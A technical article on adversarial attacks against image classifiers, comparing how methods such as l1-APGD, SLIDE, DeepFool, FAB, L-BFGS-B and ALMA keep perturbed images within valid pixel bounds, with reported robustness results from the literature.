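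The number of pixel values this step changes depends on how far each value can move before it reaches 0 or 1. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move by one half on average, so a budget of ε is enough to change roughly 2ε values. Croce and Hein prove that the expected number is at least (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, where the brackets mean rounding down. For ε = 12 that bound is 18.5, and the exact expected number is about 24.7 for images roughly the size of those in CIFAR-10. In a purely black-and-white digit, each pixel can move by either 0 or 1, so the best step with the same budget would flip exactly 12 pixels.

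Earlier l1 attacks already changed many pixels per step, because changing one at a time was too slow. Croce and Hein's result partly justifies this. It also shows that the best number of pixels to change depends on the image and the gradient, so a fixed number such as SLIDE's 31 can't be right for every image.

### l1-APGD

Croce and Hein used these results in l1-APGD, an l1 version of Auto-PGD. Changing only about 25 of 3,072 values at each step would make slow progress in a 100-step attack, so l1-APGD starts by changing many more values per step and gradually reduces the number.

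At every step it selects the pixel values with the largest gradients and moves them all by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss. It then projects exactly onto the ball and the box. At the start it moves a fifth of the values, which is 614 on CIFAR-10, with a total step size of ε. For ε = 12, each value moves by about 0.02. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack adjusts itself:

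1. It counts how many values differ from the original in the best image so far, and divides by 1.5. This is the number of values it will move from now on.
2. If that number has fallen by no more than 5% since the last check, it divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10.
3. If the number has fallen by more than 5%, it resets the step size to ε and restarts from the best image.

Towards the end, Croce and Hein's attack typically changed about 2ε values per step, as the theory predicts, although they had not fixed that number in advance.

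A second version spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε and the last 40% in the permitted ball of radius ε, always staying within the box. The best images tend to lie on edges and corners of the feasible set, where a search can take a long time to find them. These images are in the interior of a larger ball, so the attack can approach them more freely there and then project onto the smaller ball. All the robust-accuracy figures below come from this version.

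### What the exact projection did to measured robustness

Croce and Hein tested l1-APGD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 12 models, with a budget of 12. When both attacks had 100 iterations, l1-APGD lowered robust accuracy more than SLIDE did on 11 of the 12 models, by between 1.4 and 11.7 percentage points. The exception was a model with heavily masked gradients, where robust accuracy was 33.3% under SLIDE, 41.4% under l1-APGD, and 20.2% under an attack that uses no gradients.

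Croce and Hein then gave the attacks more computation, running SLIDE with ten restarts of 100 iterations and l1-APGD with five restarts for each of two losses. They compared the results with the l1 figures originally reported for five models. One model came from Madaan and colleagues, two from Maini, Wong and Kolter (trained with methods called AVG and MSD), one from Xu and Yang, and one from Kim and colleagues, which Croce and Hein had to retrain from the published code.

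| Model | Originally reported | SLIDE | l1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan | 55.0% | 55.1% | 51.9% |
| Maini AVG | 54.0% | 52.3% | 46.8% |
| Maini MSD | 53.0% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6% | 13.9% | 7.7% |
| Kim | 81.2% | 19.9% | 15.4% |

The large drops in the last two rows are weak evidence about projection. SLIDE, which uses ball-then-box, had already removed most of the apparent robustness, so the original evaluations must have had larger problems. The first three rows are more informative, because SLIDE roughly reproduced the published figures and l1-APGD lowered them by three to seven points.

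The projection probably explains only part of that difference, because l1-APGD also changes the number of pixels per step, the step size, the starting ball and the loss. To isolate the projection's effect, Croce and Hein ran each attack on two models, once with the exact projection and once with ball-then-box. The exact projection did better in almost every case. It helped l1-APGD a good deal, but it helped SLIDE and the attack by Maini and colleagues only slightly. Most of l1-APGD's lead over SLIDE therefore probably comes from its other changes.

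Croce and Hein also found evidence for exact projection in a gradient-free attack, the l1 version of Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that raise the loss. It did poorly when it placed each change on the surface of the ball and then clipped. Croce and Hein tripled the size of each proposed change and projected exactly instead. On all 12 models, the new version beat the two other gradient-free l1 attacks they tried. Because they again changed two things at once, the result doesn't show how much exact projection helped on its own.

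A stronger attack is also useful for adversarial training, where the model learns from adversarial examples that an attack generates during training. Maini and colleagues had found that training with ordinary l1 PGD gave a model with less than 8% robust accuracy at a budget of 12. Croce and Hein trained with ten steps of l1-APGD, and their model had 59.7% robust accuracy against five other attacks combined, 7.9 points more than the next best model. They don't know exactly why it worked, but they guess that ordinary l1 PGD always changes a similar number of pixels, so the model learns to resist only that kind of change.

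### Adding a cap on each pixel

An l1 attack can make large changes to a few pixels, and only the box restricts this. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (October 2026) asked how much the attacks' success depends on making such large changes. They kept the l1 budget and the box and added a cap c on how far any pixel value may move.

The cap is easy to add to the exact projection. Each pixel's change must now lie between max(−c, −xᵢ) and min(c, 1 − xᵢ), which is the interval from the l∞ case with c in place of ε. The attacker shrinks every change by λ, clips it to that interval, and finds λ by bisection. Shirian and colleagues use 32 halvings, which narrow the range for λ to about one four-billionth of the starting interval.

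They ran l1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN against six standard models (models without adversarial training), for a total of 18 combinations. FMN is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the radius of the ball as it searches. The l1 budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 20 on ImageNet. The caps ranged from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each combination, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success.

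All 18 combinations met that condition at a cap of 32/255 or lower. The median attack kept 97% of its success, but the selection rule already guarantees at least 95%, so the low caps are the more interesting result. At 32/255, no pixel value can move more than about an eighth of the way from black to white, and the attack has to spread a budget of 4 over at least 32 values. At the selected caps, the largest change to any value was typically about 80% smaller than without a cap.

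To check whether capped attacks only made smaller changes overall, Shirian and colleagues took successful capped images and reran the uncapped attack with the same total change. On CIFAR-10, the median largest change was 0.06 for capped l1-APGD and 0.31 for the uncapped version, so the cap had spread the change over more pixels.

The SLIDE results are harder to compare because the study used SLIDE's original projection without a cap and the exact projection with one. The better projection may offset some of the success lost to the cap. Shirian and colleagues point this out and treat the SLIDE results as descriptive. Leaving out the six SLIDE combinations makes little difference to the overall finding. The median is then 96.9%, and the other 12 combinations all meet the condition at caps of 16/255 or lower.

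A bigger concern is that the uncapped attacks can miss adversarial examples. Every capped image is also allowed without the cap, so a perfect attack could never do better with a cap than without one. Yet on one ImageNet model, l1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped search therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of the images, even though its projection was exact. More searching narrows such gaps. On another ImageNet model, the capped version's lead fell from 4 points after one run to 2 points after the best of five. The "97% of success retained" figure therefore compares two imperfect searches, and the uncapped one is sometimes worse.

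Results were more mixed for adversarially trained models. Against two models trained to resist l∞ attacks, l1-APGD needed full freedom to keep 95% of its success. This makes sense because such training teaches a model to withstand small changes to every pixel, so large changes to a few pixels work better.

### Clipping only at the end

Shirian and colleagues also tested what happens if the attacker ignores the cap during the search and clips the finished image. They used one CIFAR-10 model, 4,750 images, an l1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255.

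| Attack | Clipped at the end | Projected during the search |
|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD | 46.7% success | 92.2% success |
| FMN | 3.8% success | 91.9% success |

The difference for FMN is 88 percentage points. Both columns use the same model, images, budget and final constraints, so an attack in the right-hand column has no extra freedom. The columns differ in when the cap is applied. An attack that projects during the search uses the gradient computed after each correction and can move the lost change to other pixels, while one that clips at the end cannot recover it. The comparison is clearest for l1-APGD, whose own projection is already exact when there is no cap.

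Trimming probably hurts FMN more because FMN searches for the smallest change that works. Its images lie just past the point where the model's answer changes, so trimming almost any of the change moves them back across it. l1-APGD is designed to raise the loss as far as possible, so its images can lose some of the change and still fool the model.

These figures come from a cap far tighter than the box. Clipping to [0,1] at the end would remove much less from most images, so the drop should be smaller than 88 points. The figures also compare projection during the search with no enforcement until the end. When an attack clips after every step, even in the wrong order, later steps can still adjust for what clipping removed.

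### Exact projection against box first

The other October 2026 paper on this subject, *Don't Waste the Noise*, comes closer to testing the effect of exact projection. Two of the same researchers designed an attack that favours pixels with large gradients on the original image. After each step, the attack clips to a per-pixel cap, then clips to the box, and then projects onto the l1 ball. As a check, they replaced this sequence with the exact projection.

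The success rate went from 19.6% to 19.4% on CIFAR-10, from 37.9% to 37.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 36.8% to 37.2% on ImageNet. The first two tests used 1,000 images each and the third used 500. Each difference is therefore about two images, and on this evidence the exact projection made no practical difference.

That doesn't contradict Croce and Hein, who object to projecting onto the ball first because it can leave part of the budget unused. This attack projects onto the ball last, so it uses the whole budget whenever the clipped change is too large, as in the small example above.

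The exact method also has little to correct in this setting. The caps average about 12/255 and the budget allows an average change of 4/255 per value, so the attack has to change roughly a third of all values to use its budget. The box matters only for values that start within about 12/255 of black or white. An ordinary l1 attack with a budget of 12 and no cap can push a few pixels to the limits, so the choice between box first and exact projection could matter more for that attack.

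## Solvers that include the box in each step

Clipping and projection correct a step after the attacker has chosen it. An attacker can instead include the bounds when calculating the step, so that if one pixel reaches its limit, the others change more in the same step to compensate. The steepest l1 step already does this, since it moves on to the next pixel whenever one reaches black or white.

### How L-BFGS-B treats a pixel at its bound

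Szegedy and colleagues ran their 2013 attack with L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose solver for problems with upper and lower bounds, which Byrd, Lu and Nocedal described in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*. It is a quasi-Newton method, so it uses both the gradient and an estimate of the curvature, which is how the gradient changes from point to point. A full table of curvatures for Inception v3 would have about 72 billion entries, so L-BFGS-B stores only its last few steps, usually fewer than ten, and the change in the gradient over each.

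From these it builds a quadratic model of the objective around the current image x:

m(u) = L(x) + g·(u − x) + ½(u − x)·B(u − x)

Here L is the objective, which the solver minimises, g is its gradient and B is the estimated curvature matrix. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. Follow the direction of steepest descent from x. When a pixel reaches a bound, hold it there and carry on with the others, until the model stops falling.
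2. Fix the pixels that are now at a bound, and minimise the model over the rest as if they had no bounds.
3. If that answer lies outside the box, go only as far towards it as the box allows.
4. Move from x towards the resulting point, shortening the move if the real objective does not fall enough.
5. Compute the new gradient, update the model and decide afresh which pixels to fix.

Suppose the current image is (0.9, 0.5) and the model is (u₁ − 1.2)² + (u₁ − 1.2)(u₂ − 0.5) + (u₂ − 0.5)². The model is lowest at (1.2, 0.5). Clipping moves that point to (1, 0.5), where the model's value is 0.04. L-BFGS-B reaches a lower value, 0.03, at (1, 0.6). On its path, the first pixel reaches 1 when the second is at 0.55, and the second then continues alone to 0.6. The middle term links the two pixels, so the best value for the second depends on where the first has to stop. Step 1 finds the answer by itself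 here because there are only two pixels, but with thousands of free pixels that affect one another, the solver also needs step 2.

L-BFGS-B stores differences between images it has visited, all of which are valid, so none of the steps it stores leaves the box. Carlini and Wagner's objection to clipping with momentum therefore doesn't apply to it.

Szegedy and colleagues multiply the distance by a constant c and write that they looked for the smallest c that produces the target class. This is probably a slip, because the smallest change should come from the largest c that works. The method would find the true minimum distance if the loss were convex, but neural networks don't have convex losses.

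L-BFGS-B fell out of use mainly because it was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that it reliably found adversarial examples but took too much computation to run inside a training loop, which needs new examples at every step.

### Replacing the decision boundary with a hyperplane

A much faster approach simplifies the classifier instead of the objective. Let ℓ be the correct class's logit minus some wrong class's logit, and let v be the gradient of this difference with respect to the input. After a small change δ to the input, the difference is approximately ℓ + v·δ. The points where this expression equals zero form a hyperplane that approximates the curved boundary between the two classes.

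Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used the fact that the nearest point on a hyperplane has a simple formula. For the l2 norm the change is

δ = −ℓv / ‖v‖₂²

and its length is ℓ/‖v‖₂. DeepFool computes this length for every wrong class, steps to the nearest hyperplane, and repeats the calculation from there until the label changes. It finally multiplies the whole change by 1.02 to get across the boundary. It usually needed fewer than three iterations.

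They compared DeepFool with Szegedy and colleagues' attack on four networks, measuring each change as a percentage of the image's l2 norm. The times are for one image.

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS-B |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20%, 0.11 s | 25%, over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11%, 0.05 s | 12%, over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3%, 1.1 s | 2.4%, over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0%, 0.22 s | 3.9%, over 7 s |

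The difference in speed is clear, but the difference in distortion is harder to interpret because DeepFool solves a problem with no box constraint and the published algorithm never clips. An attack that is allowed to leave the box can succeed with smaller changes. Later versions of DeepFool clip after each step.

### A case where clipping falls short

In an example with the same image, (0.9, 0.5), the lead is 0.5 and v = (−2, −1), so brightening either pixel reduces the lead. DeepFool's formula gives δ = (0.2, 0.1) and the image (1.1, 0.6), which lies on the hyperplane. Clipping gives (1, 0.6), where the lead is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the model still classifies the image correctly.

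Repeating the step reduces the lead only slowly. Each time, most of the change the formula gives is to the first pixel, which cannot move, so clipping removes four fifths of the step's effect. After ten more rounds, the lead is still about 0.02.

### The nearest point that is also a valid image

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, put the box into the linearised problem:

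minimise ½‖δ‖₂² subject to ℓ + v·δ ≤ 0 and −xᵣ ≤ δᵣ ≤ 1 − xᵣ for every pixel r

They mainly wanted to prove that no change below a certain size could alter a classifier's decision. They needed an attack so they could compare that size with the smallest change found to alter the decision.

The problem is convex, so its solution is the point that satisfies the standard optimality conditions. These attach a multiplier to each constraint: λ to the hyperplane, αᵣ to the upper bound of pixel r and βᵣ to its lower bound. No multiplier can be negative, and each is zero unless its constraint holds with equality. The conditions require, for every pixel,

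δᵣ + λvᵣ + αᵣ − βᵣ = 0

If the pixel ends up strictly between black and white, αᵣ and βᵣ are both zero, so δᵣ = −λvᵣ. If it ends up white, βᵣ is zero and αᵣ = −λvᵣ − (1 − xᵣ). This cannot be negative, so −λvᵣ must be at least as large as the room available. The same argument applies to a pixel that ends up black. All three cases fit one rule:

δᵣ = −λvᵣ, clipped to the interval from −xᵣ to 1 − xᵣ

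The formula still contains a clip, but the attacker now accounts for it when choosing λ. DeepFool, by contrast, sets λ = ℓ/‖v‖₂² as if pixel values had no bounds.

As λ rises, each pixel moves further and lowers the lead until the pixel reaches its bound, after which it has no further effect. A pixel that is getting brighter reaches its bound at λ = (1 − xᵣ)/|vᵣ|, and one that is getting darker at λ = xᵣ/|vᵣ|. As in the exact l1 projection, the algorithm sorts these values and then solves one linear equation, here for the λ at which the lead reaches zero.

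In the example, the first pixel stops changing at λ = 0.1/2 = 0.05 and the second at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.05, the lead has fallen by only 0.25. After that, the first pixel contributes a fixed 0.2 and the second contributes λ, so the lead reaches zero when 0.2 + λ = 0.5, which gives λ = 0.3. The change is (0.1, 0.3) and the image is (1, 0.8). This single calculation finds the valid image on the hyperplane closest to the original, at a distance of 0.32, compared with 0.22 for the invalid answer.

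The same idea works for the other norms. For l∞, every pixel moves by the same amount t in the direction that reduces the lead, or stops at its bound if it gets there first, and the algorithm finds the smallest t that brings the lead to zero. For l1, the algorithm moves the pixels in the same order as the steepest l1 step, but stops when the lead reaches zero instead of when the budget runs out. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard also noticed that clipping an l1 step can leave the image short of the hyperplane. Their attack, *SparseFool* (2018), changes one pixel value at a time, clips it, and checks whether the image has reached the hyperplane. If it hasn't, the attack excludes that value and changes another.

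### When the box makes a difference

The box should matter most for images like MNIST digits. If every pixel is black or white, and the signs of the gradient are unrelated to the pixel values, about half the pixels are already at the limit in the direction DeepFool would move them. Clipping then removes about half of the step's effect on the lead. The boxed solution makes up for this by doubling λ for the remaining half, which makes the l2 distance about 1.4 times the unconstrained distance.

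The effect is probably small for many photographs. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) used a version of DeepFool to measure the distance from images to the decision boundary, and used the average distance to predict a network's accuracy on new data. Clipping after each step made little difference to the predictions, which the paper attributes to the boundary being so close to the images. However, the comparison used rank correlations, which would stay the same if clipping lengthened all the distances in a similar way.

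### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

A real network is not linear, so the boxed solution may still fail to change the label. Hein and Andriushchenko dealt with this by replacing ℓ with an adjustable number and using binary search to find a value that brings the image to the real boundary. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, instead recompute the hyperplane many times. Their attack, FAB, repeats these steps, typically 100 times:

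1. Compute the hyperplane for every wrong class at the current image and choose the nearest.
2. Find the nearest valid point on it twice, once from the current image and once from the original.
3. Take a weighted average of the two points, going slightly too far so as to cross the boundary, and clip the result.
4. If the new image fools the model, save it if it is the closest so far, then move a tenth of the way back to the original.

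DeepFool starts each step from the current image only, so nothing pulls it back towards the original. In FAB, the second point in step 2 provides that pull. Its weight is at most 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and shrinks as the current image nears the hyperplane. Croce and Hein keep the weight small because the hyperplane approximates the boundary well only near the current image, and the original may be much further away. At the end, FAB searches the line between its best image and the original for a closer adversarial example. It can also restart from random points near the original.

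Sometimes the hyperplane doesn't intersect the box. In the example, making both pixels white lowers the lead by only 0.7, so if the lead were 0.8, no valid image would lie on the hyperplane. FAB then moves to the corner of the box where the approximate lead is lowest, here (1, 1), and computes a new hyperplane there. For a real photograph this is a large change, because it sets every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to 0 or 1. If the corner fools the model, the attack then has to move back toward the original image.

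FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it, because ℓ and v scale by the same factor and the hyperplane stays where it was. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had proposed as a defence, with an l∞ budget of 8/255. Under PGD with cross-entropy, robust accuracy was 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million lowered it to 12.9%, and also using a larger step lowered it to 2.5%. FAB lowered it to 0.3% without any adjustment. This advantage comes from using the ratio of the logits to their gradients and doesn't depend on the box.

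### How small FAB's changes were

Croce and Hein tested FAB on three networks for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. In each group, one network had ordinary training and two had adversarial training against l∞ or l2 attacks. The table gives the mean l2 distortion of successful attacks. LRA is a slower attack that Croce, Rauber and Hein published in 2019.

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | LRA | FAB |
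|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, l∞-trained | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, l2-trained | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞-trained | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, l2-trained | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

FAB's l∞ changes were also 15% to 36% smaller than DeepFool's. In l1, FAB beat EAD, an attack designed for that norm, on four of the six networks and did slightly worse on the other two.

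FAB clearly improves on DeepFool, but it beats Carlini and Wagner's attack only slightly except on the l∞-trained MNIST network. On that network, the mean of 1.76 for Carlini and Wagner's attack makes the attack look better than it was. It still left 46.8% of images correctly classified at distance 3, and its mean would have been above 2 if it had eventually fooled the model on every image. Average robust accuracy over all the l2 tests was 45.1% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 36.4% for FAB with ten restarts, but without this network the figures are 40.9% and 40.0%. FAB with ten restarts was also faster, taking about 20 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took about an hour.

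On larger photographs, from a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD did slightly better than FAB in l∞ and l2, and FAB did better in l1.

Croce and Hein tested several versions between DeepFool and FAB, and found that the pull towards the original, the backward step and the restarts all helped. But they did not test FAB with DeepFool's simpler projection followed by a clip, so their results don't isolate the effect of including the box in the projection.

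### A gradient for every class

DeepFool and FAB need the gradient of every class's logit at each iteration to find the nearest hyperplane, while PGD needs only the gradient of one loss. This is practical with ten classes, but for Inception v3 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the gradients contain about 268 million numbers per image.

Croce and Hein therefore added a version of FAB that targets one wrong class at a time, starting with the one the model considers most likely. It needs only one gradient per iteration, regardless of the number of classes. Run against each of the ten most likely classes, it almost always gave lower robust accuracy than the standard version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though the standard version was usually better on MNIST. This suggests that looking for the nearest hyperplane at every step is often not worth the extra computation.

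### When the straight-line approximation fails

These attacks also depend on the logits changing roughly linearly between the current image and the boundary. Carlini and Wagner found some evidence that they do. For the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they followed the target class's logit along the line from the original image to its adversarial example and found a correlation above 0.9 with a straight line. But they could check only directions in which their attack had already succeeded.

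If the logits curve sharply, the hyperplane can be far from the real boundary, and the nearest point on the hyperplane, even when computed exactly, may be far from the nearest point on the boundary. If the gradient of the lead is zero, there is no hyperplane. Curvature affects L-BFGS-B less because its model includes an estimate of the curvature and because it checks that the real objective has fallen before accepting a step.

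## Clipping inside the loss, and penalties for leaving the box

An attacker can also let the optimiser's variable leave the valid range and change the objective so that leaving brings no benefit. A standard optimiser such as Adam can then run normally, because nothing else changes its variable between steps.

### A clip inside the loss leaves flat regions

Carlini and Wagner call the simplest version clipped gradient descent. The attacker replaces the classification loss f(x + δ) with

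f( min(max(x + δ, 0), 1) )

and clips once more at the end to get the image. The model only ever receives valid images, and the objection to clipping with momentum no longer applies, but the clip creates a new problem.

If u is a pixel's unclipped value, then by the chain rule the derivative of the loss with respect to u is the derivative with respect to the clipped value times the derivative of the clip, which is 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. Suppose u = 1.3, so the pixel is clipped to 1 (white), and the derivative of the loss there is 2, so darkening the pixel would reduce the loss. The derivative with respect to u is still 2 × 0 = 0, because the model receives 1 whether u is 1.3 or 1.29. Gradient descent therefore gets no signal to lower u, although the loss would start to fall once u dropped below 1.

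Plain gradient descent can overshoot a bound by at most one step, because the classification gradient vanishes as soon as the pixel crosses. Adam overshoots further because it uses a running average of past gradients. After a long run of similar gradients, it moves a pixel by about α per step. Once the gradient is zero, the average shrinks by a tenth each step, so the pixel moves about another 9α. With α = 0.03, a pixel that has just passed 1 can end up near 1.3.

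### When the distance term pulls the pixel back

Carlini and Wagner write that gradient descent "has no way to detect" that lowering such a pixel would help. That is true of the classification loss, but a minimum-norm attack also has a distance term, which their formula leaves unclipped.

Suppose the pixel's original value was 0.9, so that at u = 1.3 the change δ is 0.4. The derivative of δ² is 2δ = 0.8, so gradient descent moves the pixel towards its original value. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies δ by 0.8. After seven steps δ is below 0.1, the pixel is back in range, and the classification loss affects it again.

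The pull is not always enough:

- If the original pixel was white, δ shrinks from 0.3 to 0.24 to 0.192 and so on, but never becomes negative. Plain gradient descent brings u ever closer to 1 without crossing it, so the classification gradient stays at zero. Most MNIST pixels start at or near a bound.
- Adam weakens the pull. If the classification gradient was 10 until the pixel crossed, Adam goes on dividing by nearly 10, because its average of squared gradients loses only 0.1% per step. A pull of 0.8 then moves the pixel by about 8% of a full step.
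- An l∞ distance has a gradient only for the pixel with the largest change, so the other pixels get no pull.
- If the attacker measures distance on the clipped image, or runs a fixed-budget attack with no distance term, nothing pulls the pixel back.

If the distance is measured before clipping, the objective's minimum is always a valid image, because clipping a point outside the box reduces the distance without changing the classification loss. But gradient descent doesn't always reach that minimum. Carlini and Wagner present their tanh substitution as a smoothed version of this clip. In their tests with their best losses, the clipped objective gave larger changes than either the tanh substitution or projected gradient descent.

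### A quadratic penalty stops slightly outside

A penalty term gives the pixel a gradient outside the range. The quadratic version adds, for each pixel,

ρ · ( max(0, u − 1)² + max(0, −u)² )

where ρ is a weight the attacker chooses. Suppose brightening the pixel lowers the loss at a constant rate of 1, so that the attacker minimises −u + ρ·max(0, u − 1)². Above white the slope is −1 + 2ρ(u − 1), which is zero at

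u = 1 + 1/(2ρ)

With ρ = 10 the best value is 1.05, and with ρ = 100 it is 1.005. No finite weight gives exactly 1, because the penalty's slope is zero at the bound and cannot balance the slope of the loss there.

Raising the weight makes the problem harder to solve. Bringing this pixel to within half an 8-bit step of white requires a weight of ρ = 255. Plain gradient descent then converges only if its step size is below 1/ρ, or about 0.004, and at that step size the pixel would need at least 255 steps to go from black to white. People usually start with a small weight and raise it in stages, starting each stage from the previous stage's solution. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a textbook chapter, notes that people often use quadratic penalties for their simplicity despite "some important disadvantages".

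Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, built an l∞ attack on such a penalty. They take the interval that the ball and the box together allow each pixel value, and square the distance by which the current value lies outside it. The attack then uses Adam to minimise

w · (classification loss) + (1 − w) · (sum of squared overruns)

The attack starts with w = 0.1. If the classification gradient for a pixel is 1, the two loss terms balance when the pixel is 0.1/(2 × 0.9) = 0.056 outside the interval, or about 14/255, which is more than the common budget of 8/255. The attack therefore halves w whenever the image exceeds the interval by more than a threshold, which it gradually tightens. Five halvings would bring this pixel to within half an 8-bit step of the interval. At every iteration, the attack also tests a copy of the image that it has rounded and clipped to the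 interval, and it stops if that copy fools the model, so it doesn't rely on the penalty alone to produce a valid image.

Lin and colleagues argue that clipping after each step can work against misclassification, because the gradient doesn't account for the clip. This argument is weaker for l∞, where Weigand and colleagues proved that a sign step followed by a clip already makes the best use of the current gradient. Not clipping after each step more likely helps by letting the search pass through points outside the interval, much as l1-APGD does when it starts in a larger ball.

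In targeted attacks, Lin and colleagues' method found 0.3% to 1.3% more adversarial examples on average than Auto-PGD with the same classification loss, and took 11% to 19% less time. At a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, it beat Auto-PGD in 139 of 140 comparisons. But it also used Adam instead of sign steps, and Lin and colleagues tuned its starting threshold for each defence, while Auto-PGD ran without tuning. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the penalty itself contributed.

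### Exact penalties

Leaving out the square removes the overshoot. With the linear penalty ρ·max(0, u − 1), the objective in the one-pixel example has slope −1 below white and ρ − 1 above it. If ρ is greater than 1, the slope changes sign at the bound, so the minimum is at exactly u = 1. If ρ is less than 1, the objective keeps falling above the bound, so the pixel brightens without limit.

Optimisation researchers call this an exact penalty, because a finite weight gives the true constrained solution. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) gives the general form, a sum of terms max(0, h) for constraints h ≤ 0, and proves that the penalised and constrained problems have the same minimum if they are convex and meet a technical condition. The weight must exceed the slope of the loss at the bound. The attacker does not know this slope in advance, and it differs from pixel to pixel.

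The drawback is a kink in the objective. According to *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018), an exact penalty must in general be nonsmooth at the solution, where the optimiser has to settle. With ρ = 3 and a step size of 0.01, a pixel at 0.995 moves to 1.005, drops to 0.985, returns to 0.995 and repeats the cycle indefinitely.

Carlini and Wagner's l∞ attack applies a linear penalty to the size of the change rather than to values outside the box. They found that minimising the l∞ norm itself made the search oscillate, because only the largest change has a gradient. They replaced the norm with the sum of max(0, δᵢ − τ), where δᵢ is the change to pixel i, to penalise all changes above the threshold τ. Whenever every change was below τ, they multiplied τ by 0.9. As printed, the formula counts only pixels that get brighter, so they presumably meant the absolute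 value of δᵢ.

### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian keeps the smooth quadratic penalty and adds a linear term that cancels the overshoot. Near the upper bound, the one-pixel objective becomes

−u + μ(u − 1) + ρ(u − 1)²

The attacker minimises this, then updates the multiplier μ by adding 2ρ(u − 1), the slope of the quadratic term at the solution. With ρ = 10 and μ = 0, the first minimum is at 1.05 as before, so μ becomes 20 × 0.05 = 1. The linear term now cancels the slope of the loss, so the next minimum is at exactly 1. A curved loss would need several updates. For a bound, μ must never go below zero, because a negative multiplier would push a pixel that is well inside the range towards its limit.

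According to the lecture slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.252 Nonlinear Programming*, one of two ways to make the method converge is to bring the multiplier close to its correct value. This approach lets the attacker keep the weight ρ moderate, which avoids the tiny steps that a very large ρ requires.

### ALMA penalises misclassification and clips for the box

The best-known attack of this kind is ALMA, a minimum-norm attack that works with several distance measures, which Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*. ALMA applies its multiplier to misclassification, the constraint for which Carlini and Wagner had to search for c. Rony and colleagues observe that the box is easy to handle by projection, so they clip to [0,1] after every step and leave the box constraint out of the rest of their formulas.

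For that constraint, ALMA uses Croce and Hein's rescaled margin with the sign reversed, so the result, y, is negative when the model errs. The attack adds a penalty P to the distance:

P = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 if y ≥ 0

P = μy / (1 − ρy) if y < 0

At each step, the slope of P at the current y becomes the new estimate of μ. With μ = ρ = 1, the new estimate is 2.125 for a correctly classified image at y = 0.5 and 0.44 for an adversarial image at y = −0.5. The weight on misclassification therefore rises within a single run while the attack is failing and falls once it succeeds.

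A textbook augmented Lagrangian solves each inner problem nearly to completion before it updates the multiplier μ. Rony and colleagues found this too slow, but updating μ at every step made it spike, so they smooth it with a running average. On one MNIST digit, smoothing cut the final l2 distortion from 2.13 to 1.71. Every ten steps, the attack multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has found no adversarial example and y has not fallen by at least 5%.

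ALMA needs far less computation than Carlini and Wagner's attack. Over three CIFAR-10 models, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached a median l2 distortion of 0.40 with about 78,000 forward passes per image, while ALMA reached 0.40 with 100 passes and 0.38 with 1,000. ALMA was less accurate in l1. On ImageNet, its median l1 distortion with 1,000 iterations was 12.1, compared with 7.6 for FMN, although ALMA succeeded on every image and FMN on 94%.

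ALMA combines clipping with a momentum-based optimiser, so Carlini and Wagner's objection to clipping applies to it. The results show that the attack works well anyway, but they provide no evidence about penalties for leaving the box.

| Attack | What the penalty or multiplier covers | How it enforces the box |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | misclassification | L-BFGS-B |
| Carlini and Wagner, l2 | misclassification | tanh substitution |
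| ALMA | misclassification | clip after every step |
| Constrained Gradient Descent | leaving the l∞ ball or the box | penalty, then a clip on the tested copy |
| PWCF | every constraint | exact penalty |

### Folding thousands of bounds into one constraint

The last attack in the table comes from Liang and colleagues, who wanted a solver that would accept almost any distance measure. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (2022), an earlier version of the work, explains that established general-purpose solvers such as Knitro and Ipopt were unsuitable because they require smooth functions, while the l1 and l∞ distances and many network layers have kinks. PyGRANSO can handle functions with kinks. *NCVX* (2022) presents it as a general solver for constrained deep learning, with robustness evaluation as one application.

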